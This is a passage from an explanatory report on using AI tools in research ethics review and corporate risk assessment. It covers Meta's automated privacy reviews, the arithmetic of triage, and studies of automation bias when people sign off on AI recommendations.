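The comparison is rough, because the team calculated agreement among the models slightly differently from agreement between models and people, and it doesn't show that the people were right. It still suggests that a company shouldn't be very reassured when two models reach the same verdict, since models can agree with each other and still disagree with experienced people.

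Some researchers would rather have models debate ethical questions than score them. *Simulating Ethics* (2025) presents a prototype called ADEPT, in which several AI agents debate a medical dilemma, each from a different ethical perspective. A real committee meets with one mix of perspectives, but software can rerun the debate with a different mix. If the recommendation changes, the committee learns that its own decision may depend on who attended. It doesn't learn which mix was right, and if one model runs every agent, they may all overlook the same thing.

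Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect tools to help more with biomedical studies, where risks such as a drug's known side effects are often measurable. The risk that an interview damages someone's reputation is more a matter of opinion. They accept that boards will keep differing on such questions, but hope a tool could make a single board more consistent over time.

### Agreement with a board as the standard

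One way to test a tool is to compare it with a board's past decisions, and the Chat-IRB design includes this comparison. The result could depend on which board is used, because boards given the same application have often reached different decisions or asked for different changes.

Suppose a board and a tool each decide whether to approve a study. If the board is right with probability a, the tool is right with probability t, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree with probability a × t + (1 − a) × (1 − t). When the board is right 80 percent of the time, a perfect tool would agree with it in 80 percent of cases, and a tool that was also right 80 percent of the time would agree in 68 percent. A tool that copied all the board's decisions, including its mistakes, would agree in 100 percent. An institution that chose its tool by how often it agreed with the board would therefore choose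 the copy over the perfect tool.

The beauty-video proposal is a real example of the difficulty. The university's IRB had already approved it as exempt, after its staff made sure that precautions were in place. Judged against the IRB's decision, a tool that raised no objections would have received a perfect score, and both ethicists' concerns would have counted as false alarms.

A more modest test is whether a tool matches a board's decisions about as well as another board would. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* applied this test to an automated reviewer of machine-learning papers, using balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers. The automated reviewer scored 69 percent against the decisions of one conference. People scored 66 percent in an experiment at another conference, where two committees judged the same papers. These scores mean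 that the automated reviewer's rejection rate was 38 percentage points higher for papers the conference had rejected than for papers it had accepted, while the gap for people was 32 points. The comparison isn't exact because the papers were different. It supports the claim that the software can substitute for a committee about as well as a second committee could, though that is a low standard when committees disagree this much.

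A document with a known flaw is a better standard for testing a model. The organizers of AAAI-26, an AI conference, used a language model to review every submitted paper within 24 hours, and tested the system on published papers in which they had planted errors. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the system, which added steps and tools to the model, caught significantly more errors than the same kind of model without them. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. This kind of test works just as well when the planted flaw is an unsafe dose or a missing safeguard. It can't settle a question like the contractor's invitations, because whoever plants the flaw has to decide beforehand that it is one.

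### What better models can and can't fix

None of these tests of ethics documents used a model from late 2026. GPT-4.1, used in the consent-form study published in October 2026, dates from 2025, and most of the other tests used older models. Their error rates are best read as results for past models rather than estimates for current ones. On the Japanese protocol, the move from GPT-4 to GPT-4o alone raised the number of fully correct summaries of the aims from three out of ten to eight out of ten.

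Better models will probably remove most linguistic errors, such as dropped abbreviations, misread negatives and poor results in Korean. They may also make fewer mistakes when a form doesn't mention a subject. GPT-4.1 saw only the passages that the search had selected, but a model given the whole form could check that a subject never comes up. Fukataki and colleagues had trouble with PDF files that stored text as images, which is a file-handling problem and probably temporary.

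A lack of local knowledge is a different kind of limit. A model might well suggest that the farm workers meet the researcher somewhere their employer won't see them, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues mention such advice as a possible use. But suppose the town library shares a parking lot with the contractor's office. A board member who lives nearby would know this, but a model could account for it only if someone had written it down where the model could find it.

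Some local knowledge is easy to write down, such as the format a hospital expects for protocols, and software could easily check it. *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* (Kusterbeck, 2025) reported that members of one hospital board concluded that AI had written certain protocols because they didn't follow the hospital's format. Human boards don't always have local knowledge either. An independent board that reviews a study for 40 hospitals probably doesn't know the area around each one. How a tool compares with human reviewers therefore depends on which board it would assist or replace.

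A model also can't be held accountable for a decision, however accurate it becomes. After the GAO's undercover test, investigators could interview the boards' staff and members about what had worried them. A model can give reasons too, and newer models show reasoning steps that a reader can check for errors. But a model can't lose its position, apologize to an injured participant or be ashamed of what it approved.

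People rely on many instruments that can't be held responsible for their results. A hospital, for example, takes responsibility for its blood analyzer. The comparison works fairly well when a language model extracts facts, because the institution can measure the error rate and decide whether it is acceptable. It works less well for value judgments, which have no correct reading to calibrate the tool against. If the tool recommends approval and the board has no reasons of its own, nobody has really made the judgment that the institution is responsible for.

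Joel Seah, who proposed Chat-IRB with Porsdam Mann and colleagues, said in an interview that legal scholars and policymakers still have to work out who is liable when an AI-assisted decision contributes to harm. He also asked how often anyone has traced harm to a human board's decision. If that has rarely happened, the accountability that an AI tool would weaken may already be limited.

### The problem of precedent

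Past decisions are attractive training material because they already exist and are specific to the institution, but they also contain its mistakes. A board that always discusses consent but often skips comparing risks and benefits, as in the recorded meetings, would train its model to do the same. Porsdam Mann and colleagues suggest that training on past cases could partly make up for a model's lack of empathy, since those cases are examples of human empathy and judgment. That would require records of how members reasoned, and many records will include only the decision.

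Suppose the board approved three earlier studies in which employers handed out the invitations, and nobody discussed whether they should. The tool finds these studies and reports that the farm-worker protocol is consistent with precedent. When a member objects to the contractor's role, the consistency check prompts the board to explain why it is departing from its earlier decisions. She then has to defend her objection against three approvals that never addressed the issue.

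The same check would also protect a researcher from a board that demands a change it has never asked of anyone else, and from contradictory demands by different members. If the board had once refused a study because an employer did the recruiting, a member raising the same objection could use the tool to find that decision, even if everyone else had forgotten it. The harm comes from treating a past decision as evidence that a practice is right, when it may only show that nobody questioned it.

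Seah prefers the term "decision summary" to "precedent" for this reason. Boards, like judges, should be free to depart from earlier decisions for good reasons and to disregard those that now look mistaken. He proposes regular audits of the archive, with a warning attached to any biased decision that the institution keeps. He suggests comparing a board with others through a national database of anonymized summaries to find out whether it has been too cautious. He also argues that bias is easier to correct in a model than in a person, who may not change even after someone points it out.

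These are sensible measures, but an audit can remove only the mistakes the auditors recognize. A national database would show what most boards do, and most boards could be making the same mistake. Records of what happened after approval would help more. Boards already receive reports when participants suffer unexpected serious harm, and an archive that linked those reports to the original decisions would show which approvals went badly. It still couldn't show which refusals were mistakes, because those studies never took place.

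Retraining could make the problem worse. In the Chat-IRB design, the tool is retrained on cases in which the board's final decision differed from the tool's output. Suppose the tool misses 20 serious flaws in a year and an attentive board corrects 12 of them, leaving 12 errors to use in retraining. If the members then come to trust the tool and correct only 6, the auditors will see half as many disagreements and may conclude that the tool has improved. To tell whether the tool has improved or the members are deferring to it, the board would have to judge some applications before seeing the tool's output.

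A better model could help here if the institution used it to criticize past decisions, which a capable model can do as readily as it can imitate them. For example, a tool could present each precedent with the best argument against it. Training a model to reproduce the board's decisions makes it less likely to criticize them.

### Time for hard cases, or pressure for speed

Supporters hope that software will free board members for the hard cases. This doesn't depend on a model having good judgment, since finding missing signatures and contradictions between documents takes little judgment. Seah said a tool could also help a board that has little expertise in ethics, since a short compulsory training course is unlikely to provide much. He even asked whether such a board might be right to defer to a tool that had proved accurate. He has also co-written a paper supporting the use of such tools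 to build up ethics review in poorer countries.

The case for automation may be strongest where a review board lacks expertise, because the alternative is often a weak review or none. Mistakes would also be hardest to catch there. Seah himself points out that a board without the expertise to review a study may also be unable to judge the tool's analysis of it. He wants institutions to think about what knowledge their members will need, and to do so before the tools become routine.

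*Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) reported that critics worry about over-reliance and bias, and that some researchers are exploring ways to adapt models to particular ethical standards and cultures. Critics also fear commercial pressure for speed, which even an unbiased tool would not remove, since a board that competes on turnaround time could use it to employ fewer reviewers. A tool could also slow reviews by raising more concerns. Seah thinks the delay would be justified if the concerns were real and the board had been overlooking them. But a board that sells speed would be tempted to set the tool to raise fewer concerns.

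Pressure on ethics boards to get through more applications will grow if AI speeds up the rest of research. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) calls ethics approval the most human-centered step in biomedical research. Based on a literature review, it estimates that AI of the time could roughly double the speed of research, and that future systems might make some mental tasks up to 100 times faster. The eight senior researchers consulted for the paper doubted that designing and running experiments would speed up so much. In a hypothetical 100-day project, ethics review takes 10 days. If everything else becomes ten times faster, the project takes 19 days, and the review's share rises from 10 percent to 53 percent. The researchers would then be waiting mainly for the board, and its managers would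 have a strong reason to use any time saved by software to process more applications.

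## Triage: which projects a person sees, and Meta's automated risk review

When an organization has more projects than its reviewers can read carefully, it can either give every project a quick look or use triage, so that people examine only the projects that seem risky. A project that triage clears usually goes ahead, and nobody looks at it again unless something goes wrong.

### How ethics boards sort studies

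The Common Rule sorts studies into three tracks, mainly by type. The exempt track covers research that usually carries little risk, such as ordinary classroom research, surveys of adults and some uses of existing records. The official list for expedited review includes studies that take small blood samples, collect saliva or record people's voices.

Sorting studies by type is quick and predictable, but type is only a rough sign of risk. An anonymous survey of adults about childhood abuse can be exempt, just like an anonymous survey about coffee. If someone could trace sensitive answers to the people who gave them, a board member has to check how the researchers will protect privacy, but that limited check doesn't cover whether the questions will distress anyone.

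The documentation rules also favor lighter review, because people who want more scrutiny have to justify it. Since the 2017 revision, a study on the expedited list counts as minimal risk unless the reviewer decides otherwise, and a reviewer who does so must record the reason. A board that wants to review an expedited study again every year must also explain why. The burden is small, and it probably stops boards from reviewing harmless work too heavily.

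Boards also apply the tracks inconsistently, as the survey of 68 hospitals that handled the same study showed. Expedited reviews there took longer than full-meeting reviews, so sorting projects into tracks doesn't save time by itself.

### Questionnaires that return a risk level

HHS publishes flow charts that take researchers through the exemption rules one question at a time, and universities have turned similar questions into online forms. A form might ask whether the study involves children, and then whether anyone could identify the participants from the data. Software that follows fixed rules always gives the same result for the same answers, whereas the 68 hospitals were inconsistent.

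In 2015, federal agencies proposed an online tool for exemption decisions. An institution could have relied on its result without further checks, as long as the researcher had answered accurately. Many commenters objected that they couldn't judge a tool that didn't exist yet, and the agencies left it out of the final rule. The Common Rule still doesn't specify who makes exemption decisions. HHS recommends that researchers not make their own, because they have a conflict of interest.

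Few institutions have published a comparison of researchers' own exemption decisions with an IRB's, so there is little evidence on how often researchers wrongly exempt themselves. Researchers could agree with the IRB on most studies and still wrongly exempt many of those that need review. Suppose researchers classify 1,000 studies, the IRB thinks 100 of them need review, and they agree on 95 percent of the total. The 50 disagreements could all come from cautious researchers requesting unnecessary reviews, which wastes some staff time, but they could also all be wrong exemptions, in which case half of the studies that needed review didn't get it.

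Since 2020, Canadian federal departments that want to automate decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit or a permit, have had to complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. It contains dozens of questions about the system, the data, the people affected and the planned safeguards, and it produces an impact level from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high). The level determines what the department has to do. The software may decide cases without a person at levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

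A few answers can therefore determine whether a person sees any of the cases. Suppose a system has a raw impact score of 58 percent, which puts it at level III. If the department's answers about safeguards earn at least 80 percent of the available points, the raw score falls by 15 percent, to about 49 percent. That puts the system at level II, where the department no longer needs a person to make each decision.

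Departments fill in the assessment themselves, so it has the usual weaknesses of self-description. But a department can't easily avoid the duties attached to the level the assessment produces. It also has to publish the results, so journalists and people affected by the system can look for answers that seem wrong. Companies that sort their own products rarely publish anything comparable.

### What happens to the time saved

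Triage reduces the number of projects that people read, but it can raise or lower the number of problems they catch. In this invented example, a company reviews 20,000 projects a year, and 200 of them have a serious problem. When people read every project, they catch 100 of the 200. The company then brings in a tool that clears 18,000 projects and sends the other 2,000 to people, including 160 of the 200 with a serious problem.

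| Arrangement | Problems that reach a person | Share people catch | Problems caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read all 20,000 projects | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| Triage, and reviewers spend longer on each project | 160 | 70% | 112 |
| Triage, and staff cuts leave reviewers as rushed as before | 160 | 50% | 80 |

The last two rows use the same tool. To match the old total, human reviewers have to catch 100 of the 160 problems that reach them, or 62.5 percent. Triage protects more people than the old process did only if reviewers catch more than that.

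With the same number of reviewers, each of the 2,000 projects could get ten times as much attention as before. With half the reviewers it could get five times as much, and with a tenth of them it would get the same as before. The company could therefore cut some reviewers and still give each project more attention. But the reviewers have to spend the extra time on something useful, such as questioning the team or trying out the product, because they would learn little from reading the same form a third time.

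Reviewers might also do better because problems are more common in what they read. In the example, the share of projects with a serious problem rises from 1 percent to 8 percent. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images for a target object missed it 7 percent of the time when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent of the time when only 1 percent did. Reading about a project is a different task, but reviewers may well stay more alert when they find problems more often.

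More generally, let r be the share of seriously flawed projects that triage sends to people, and d the share of those that people catch. If the tool fixes nothing by itself, the overall detection rate is r × d. To match an earlier detection rate of h₀, people need d = h₀ / r. If h₀ is 50 percent and the tool sends people 60 percent of the flawed projects, they must catch 83 percent of those to match the old process. If the tool sends them half or fewer, even perfect reviewers cannot do better than the old process.

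Automated triage can match the old process more easily where that process was poor. If people reading everything caught only 30 percent of the problems, reviewers in the example would need to catch 37.5 percent of those that still reach them. Many tools also attach requirements to the projects they clear, and some of those requirements will prevent harm. If they fixed 10 of the 40 problems that no person sees, reviewers would need to catch 90 of the other 160, or about 56 percent.

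However, the 40 problems in the cleared group are unlikely to be a random selection. A tool that sorts by familiar signs of risk will tend to clear projects with unfamiliar risks, and these may include some of the worst. The 40 problems are also hard to find afterwards. Only one cleared project in 450 has a serious problem, so an audit of a few hundred could easily miss them all.

### Meta's reviews under its FTC settlements

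Meta is the best-documented case of a large company automating this kind of triage. It has to review products for privacy partly because it settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in 2012 over its handling of personal data, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that settlement.

According to *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, on the compliance blog Radical Compliance, the 2019 settlement also brought independent audits every other year until 2039 and strict new expectations for privacy controls. Michel Protti, who later oversaw the automation, moved into his product privacy job as part of the settlement. The FTC's order, which took effect in 2020, requires a privacy review of every new or modified product before launch. The order is about users' personal information, so it doesn't impose a general duty on Meta to ask whether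 a feature will spread falsehoods or make teenagers miserable, though Meta's own reviews also covered such questions.

Meta's review process had problems before the company automated it. In 2023, the FTC alleged that an evaluator had found "gaps and weaknesses" in Meta's privacy program, according to MediaPost's *Meta Can't Halt FTC Bid To Restrict Use Of Teens' Data*. The agency also alleged that coding errors in Messenger Kids between 2017 and 2019 had let children communicate with people their parents hadn't approved. These allegations concern a period when people did nearly all the reviewing.

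The FTC responded with a much tougher proposal. It would have barred Meta from launching new products unless an assessor confirmed that the privacy program had no weaknesses, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. An outsider would then have decided whether products could launch, instead of checking Meta's review process every other year. The proposal is not in force. The FTC (2024) ruled that it had the authority to modify the order, but an appeals court later let Meta's challenge go ahead. The US government asked the trial court to reject Meta's latest attempt to stop the proceedings, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026). Meta argues that only the court has jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

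### The 2025 plan

For years, before Meta launched a new feature, teams of reviewers assessed whether it could violate users' privacy, harm minors or spread misleading content. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* that Meta would soon automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments, according to internal documents obtained by the US public radio network NPR.

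Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases the team then gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies areas of risk and lists requirements for addressing them. The team must verify that it has met these requirements before it launches. A person may still review the project if it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback, but this no longer happens by default. Previously, an update could not reach users until risk assessors had approved it.

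This gave product teams considerable power over their own reviews. Allyn and Bond reported that the teams would decide whether a project got a manual review, and the teams also confirmed their own fixes. HHS advises against letting researchers exempt their own studies, and a product team has at least as strong a conflict of interest. According to NPR, Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Zvika Krieger, the company's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta doesn't judge them mainly on privacy.

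If the hypothetical homework app went through such a process, the tool might require an opt-out button for the late-evening messages, and the team could truthfully confirm that the app had one. But nobody outside the team would read what the cartoon tutor wrote to a lonely 14-year-old unless the team asked someone to.

Reviewers may have lost power over the projects they did see. The technology news site The Information reported in February 2025 that privacy teams might lose the authority to delay launches, according to EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight*. Without that authority, reviewers could only advise, and a product could launch on schedule whatever problems they found.

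### What Meta and its critics disagree about

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still using human expertise for "novel and complex issues." The documents showed that the company was considering automated reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, violent content and falsehoods. Fortune (2025) said the technology was slated to take over these areas, a stronger claim than NPR's.

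Both accounts could be accurate. A sensitive area contains many harmless changes, such as a new color for a button in the parental controls, and a company that makes thousands of small updates might reasonably automate 90 percent of its reviews. In the invented example, too, nine projects out of ten never reach a person. But somebody has to judge which decisions are low-risk, and at Meta this depended on the team's answers, the tool and the team's willingness to ask for help. If the sorting misses a danger, Meta's records will list the project as a low-risk decision.

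Meta's account of what the tool does has also varied. Rob Sherman, a privacy and AI policy leader at the company, wrote in June 2025 that the tool flagged the legal and policy requirements that applied to a product and played no part in decisions about risk. CPO Magazine's *Meta Announces New Layoff of Privacy Compliance Employees* relayed his description of the tool as mainly a way to save experts time. This is hard to reconcile with an "instant decision", unless he was describing only one part of the system. If a project can launch without expert review, even a tool that only lists requirements determines which risks get checked, because nobody checks the ones it omits.

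Several insiders expected the change to cause harm. A former executive told Allyn and Bond that launching more products faster, with less scrutiny and opposition, meant "you're creating higher risks." Another former employee called the plan almost self-defeating, because the scrutiny after each launch regularly turns up issues Meta should have taken more seriously. A current employee close to the reviews called it "fairly irresponsible." These people know the process well, though some may have had jobs or past work to defend.

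Other insiders saw a case for some automation. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, said a company that wants both speed and quality needs more AI because people can only do so much, but she wanted people to check the systems. Krieger also thought Meta could streamline its reviews, but he warned that their quality would suffer if it went too far. He said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks."

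The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, published the most sweeping criticism. In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that AI replicates patterns, so a tool trained on Meta's past decisions would approve whatever Meta used to approve and miss new kinds of risk. The worry about copying is sound if the tool learned from old decisions, but Meta has not published enough about the tool's training to show whether it did. The claim that AI can't identify new risks goes too far, since language models have helped people think of harms they would otherwise have missed, as in the study with stories about health products.

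The same article also describes a failure of human review, which complicates the case for the old process. An internal Meta policy allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." Legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the policy, as had Meta's chief ethicist, though they may have signed off without deliberating. Most parents would have rejected it immediately. Meta changed its rules after news organizations reported on the chatbots.

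Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji blame Meta's leaders, who they believe put growth ahead of safety whatever the staff advise. If that is true, bringing back human reviewers would not be enough. But Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji also point out that automation removes employees who might push back or become whistleblowers. This is a loss even if those employees are usually overruled, because journalists and regulators learned about several of Meta's problems from people inside the company.

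Meta told NPR that it audits the decisions its automated systems make on projects that no person assesses. It also said it had put more than $8 billion into its privacy program, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* (2025). Audits are the right kind of safeguard, but Meta has not published how many decisions it audits or how many turn out to be wrong. The spending shows that the program is large, but not that it catches every risk.

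Users in the European Union may have more protection. According to an internal announcement, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would keep control of decisions and oversight for EU products and user data. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires large platforms to police themselves more strictly than US law does. EMARKETER concluded that the changes would not apply to EU risk assessments, while Allyn and Bond wrote more cautiously that EU users "could be somewhat insulated." But keeping the Irish headquarters in charge would not prevent it from using an automated tool.

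### The staff cuts of October 2025

On October 23, 2025, Protti told employees in Meta's risk organization that the company was eliminating some of their jobs. His memo, quoted in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025), said that moving from "bespoke, manual reviews" to a more consistent, automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes." He wrote that the company needed fewer employees in some areas because technology could now handle many routine decisions and people could focus on complex, high-impact work.

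Protti didn't say how many employees were affected. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) cited a New York Times report that more than 100 people, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, were losing their jobs. CPO Magazine, citing the same newspaper, wrote that some of the 100 or more were moving to other jobs. Radical Compliance noted that the affected teams seemed to be responsible for complying with the 2019 settlement. A Meta spokesperson said the changes reflected "the maturity of our program" and would help the company innovate faster while keeping high compliance standards.

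The memo promised more attention to hard cases and a smaller review staff. Both are possible if the number of projects that people read falls by a larger proportion than the staff. If people read a tenth as many projects and the staff falls to four fifths of its earlier size, each remaining project can get eight times as much attention. If the staff also falls to a tenth, each project gets no more attention than before. Meta hasn't said how many reviewers it had or how many projects they still read, so outsiders can't tell how much more attention, if any, each project gets.

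AI may not explain all of the cuts either. Radical Compliance noted that the published parts of the memo mentioned automation but not AI, and that Meta had hired heavily in the early 2020s, laid people off in 2023 and then hired again. Meta might well have cut the jobs anyway and named technology as the reason. The reason matters less to people who use Meta's products than whether the remaining reviewers have enough time.

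In January 2026, Meta's leaders planned a reorganization in which AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, according to *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation. Meta laid off 10 percent of its staff in May and dropped its plans for a second round in November. It is not public how many of the people laid off worked in risk review.

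### Meta's account in March 2026

Meta gave its fullest public description of the system in March 2026. According to Protti, in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, the company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Experts used to spend hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a review could start. The system now fills in much of this documentation, finds the legal requirements that apply, and scans proposals for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Meta says it wants a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default."

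Some of this sounds like a real improvement. Software should be better than a tired lawyer at checking a product against hundreds of privacy laws. Before a product is finished, a team can fix problems more easily and has less reason to resist doing so. If the system really examines code, it has evidence that doesn't depend on how the team described the project. Protti also describes continuous monitoring after launch, which most ethics boards barely attempt.

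The article is less clear about what people do. In most cases, AI does "a first pass" while experts are "double checking for accuracy" and concentrating on new and important problems. If experts check the result for every project, Meta no longer relies on triage to decide which projects a person sees. If they check only a sample, most projects launch on the tool's decision alone, as in the 2025 documents. Protti doesn't say what share of results experts check, but the use of manual work as a fallback suggests that they check a sample.

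If Meta does 20,000 reviews a year and a full-time employee works 1,800 hours, a half-hour check of every project would require about six employees, and a ten-hour review of every project would require about 111. Meta could easily afford the half-hour checks, but they may catch few of the problems that ten-hour reviews would find.

Protti calls the results "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no figures for problems caught, problems missed or false alarms. He also doesn't explain how the comparison with the manual process worked. A system that applies safeguards more consistently is better in one respect, but it could still overlook the same danger every time.

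### Results so far

No public evidence shows whether Meta's automated reviews catch more or fewer serious problems than its human reviewers did. The company has not released results from its audits. The independent assessments under the FTC order go to the agency, which doesn't routinely publish them in full. Journalists have reported on the plans and the layoffs, but nobody has publicly traced a harmful feature to a decision by the review tool.

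Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, which summarizes the Reuters investigation, reports figures from 2026 showing that major technical and security incidents at Meta rose 40 percent from the previous year and that staff spent 70 percent more time resolving them. Code changes that reached users rose 36 percent. If the incident and code-change figures cover similar periods and products, incidents per change rose by only about 3 percent (1.40 / 1.36 = 1.03).

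On that reading, each change was about as risky as before, but there were many more changes. This fits the former executive's warning that launching more, faster, creates more risk. It doesn't show that the review got worse, and the investigation doesn't link the incidents to risk review. The figures would also leave out most of the harms an ethics review looks for, since a feature can make teenagers anxious while working exactly as its engineers intended.

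A security failure in June 2026 is a similar case. Muncaster (2026), in *Meta AI Bug Exposes Over 20,000 Instagram Accounts*, reported that a flaw in one of Meta's AI tools had let intruders into users' accounts because email addresses weren't verified during password resets. According to Politis, hackers used a new AI customer support tool that month to enter high-profile Instagram accounts, including a dormant Obama White House page. Ideally, a product review would catch this kind of flaw. But it isn't public whether the tool went through the automated process, what the team wrote on the questionnaire, or whether a person looked at it, and human reviewers often miss security bugs too.

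Meta has been more open about content moderation, the separate job of removing posts that break its rules. In a statement quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), the company said its newer AI systems made 13 percent fewer enforcement mistakes than people and found 10 percent more violations. Employees called the shift a mess. They said the systems misunderstood nuance, particularly outside English, and that some teams were at half or two thirds of their former size. Both accounts could be right, because a system can do better on average and much worse on unusual cases when few people remain to correct it.

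Critics can at least dispute the moderation figures. Product risks are harder to count, since serious ones are rare and may take years to appear, but Meta could publish how many projects people read, how many reviewers it employs, and what its audits found. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji want the law to require companies to publish the full assessments. Canadian departments already publish an assessment for each system. A company could reasonably resist full publication because it might reveal unreleased products or help attackers, but publishing totals would carry little of that risk.

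## The human sign-off on an AI recommendation

Organizations that use review tools usually promise that a person has the final say. The design for Chat-IRB leaves final decisions to board members, and Meta says that its experts double-check the system's work. A sign-off protects people only if the person signing would notice the tool's errors. Since the 1990s, psychologists have been testing whether people notice such errors, first in flight simulators and more recently with medical scans and moral dilemmas.

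### Automation bias and its two errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation, or its lack of one, without adequate checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

Both errors could happen in the review of the study of heat illness among farm workers. If the tool wrongly reports that the protocol has a plan for workers with urgent symptoms, and the reviewer approves the study on that basis, she makes an error of commission. If the tool doesn't mention that the workers' employer will hand out the invitations, and she never thinks about it, she makes an error of omission. She could avoid the first error by looking for the plan in the protocol, but she could avoid the second only by thinking of the concern herself.

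Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a target centered while watching gauges and a map. Half also had a computer aid that announced events and gave instructions. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

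| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid improved the students' overall performance, which is a good reason to use one. But they missed 41 percent of the events it didn't announce, compared with 3 percent for students who had only the gauges. On average, they underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. Warning reviewers that a tool makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough.

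Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today (2000) described a simulation in which nearly all of them shut down an engine because of a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators were available. Afterwards, the pilots said the message alone would not justify a shutdown. Skitka suggested that people take mental shortcuts, make less effort when they share a task, and treat computers as authorities.

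A second signature may not help much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made errors of omission and commission about as often as people working alone. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission, which are probably more dangerous in ethics review.

### Experiments with AI advice

Medicine offers some of the clearest evidence, because researchers can compare people's answers with a known diagnosis. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed several such experiments. In one, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones. In another, ten breast-screening readers looked at cancers that an AI had missed. Their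 median detection rate was 71 percent working alone and 39 percent with the AI's prompts.

In a third experiment, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received advice from a language model. For half of them, the advice contained serious errors in three of six cases, and that half reasoned less accurately than the physicians who received the model's unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

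These results probably exaggerate the everyday danger. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test mammograms, far more often than a real product's would be, and no patient depended on the answers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies* (2025) reports that many experiments that found automation bias used online workers with no stake in the task, whereas experts doing realistic work showed much weaker bias or none. An IRB member reading a real protocol is closer to those experts.

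Moral judgments can't be scored against an agreed set of right answers, but researchers can measure how much advice changes them. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Some participants heard six actors, posing as other participants, all give the same unusual answer. Others heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI, which gave either only an answer or an answer with one or two sentences of moral reasoning. The AI that gave reasons swayed people about as much as the six actors did, and clearly more than the AI that gave only answers. The team had recorded the messages in advance, so no language model took part. But review tools also give reasons, and a model can easily produce a sentence about harm minimization.

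*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that about a third of participants reversed their judgment of a classic dilemma after reading a model's counterargument. The study did not compare the model's counterarguments with ones from people. Changing your mind after hearing a good argument is part of deliberation, so a reversal isn't necessarily a mistake, but the danger is that bad arguments may also persuade people.

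Advice seems to affect what people do less reliably than what they say. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants preferred the AI's advice, but neither human nor AI advice changed their decisions when money was at stake. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which advice to be dishonest made people more dishonest, whether it came from a person or an AI. A reviewer who signs off on someone else's project usually has no money at stake, so her decision may be closer to a response to a hypothetical dilemma.

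People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public on an identification task. Cadets showed automation bias in 3.9 percent of cases and the public in 9.0 percent, but both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. In a trial that Sánchez reviewed, physicians scored 76 percent on difficult cases with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. If a review tool became that much better than its reviewers, their overrides could make the review worse.

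The best results come from tasks where people can easily check what the machine flags. In a Swedish trial with almost 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload fell by 44 percent. A radiologist can look at the spot the AI has marked. An ethics board member can just as easily check a warning that the consent form and the protocol give different doses. But she has to redo most of the analysis to check a statement that the benefits outweigh the risks.

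### How much the second look adds

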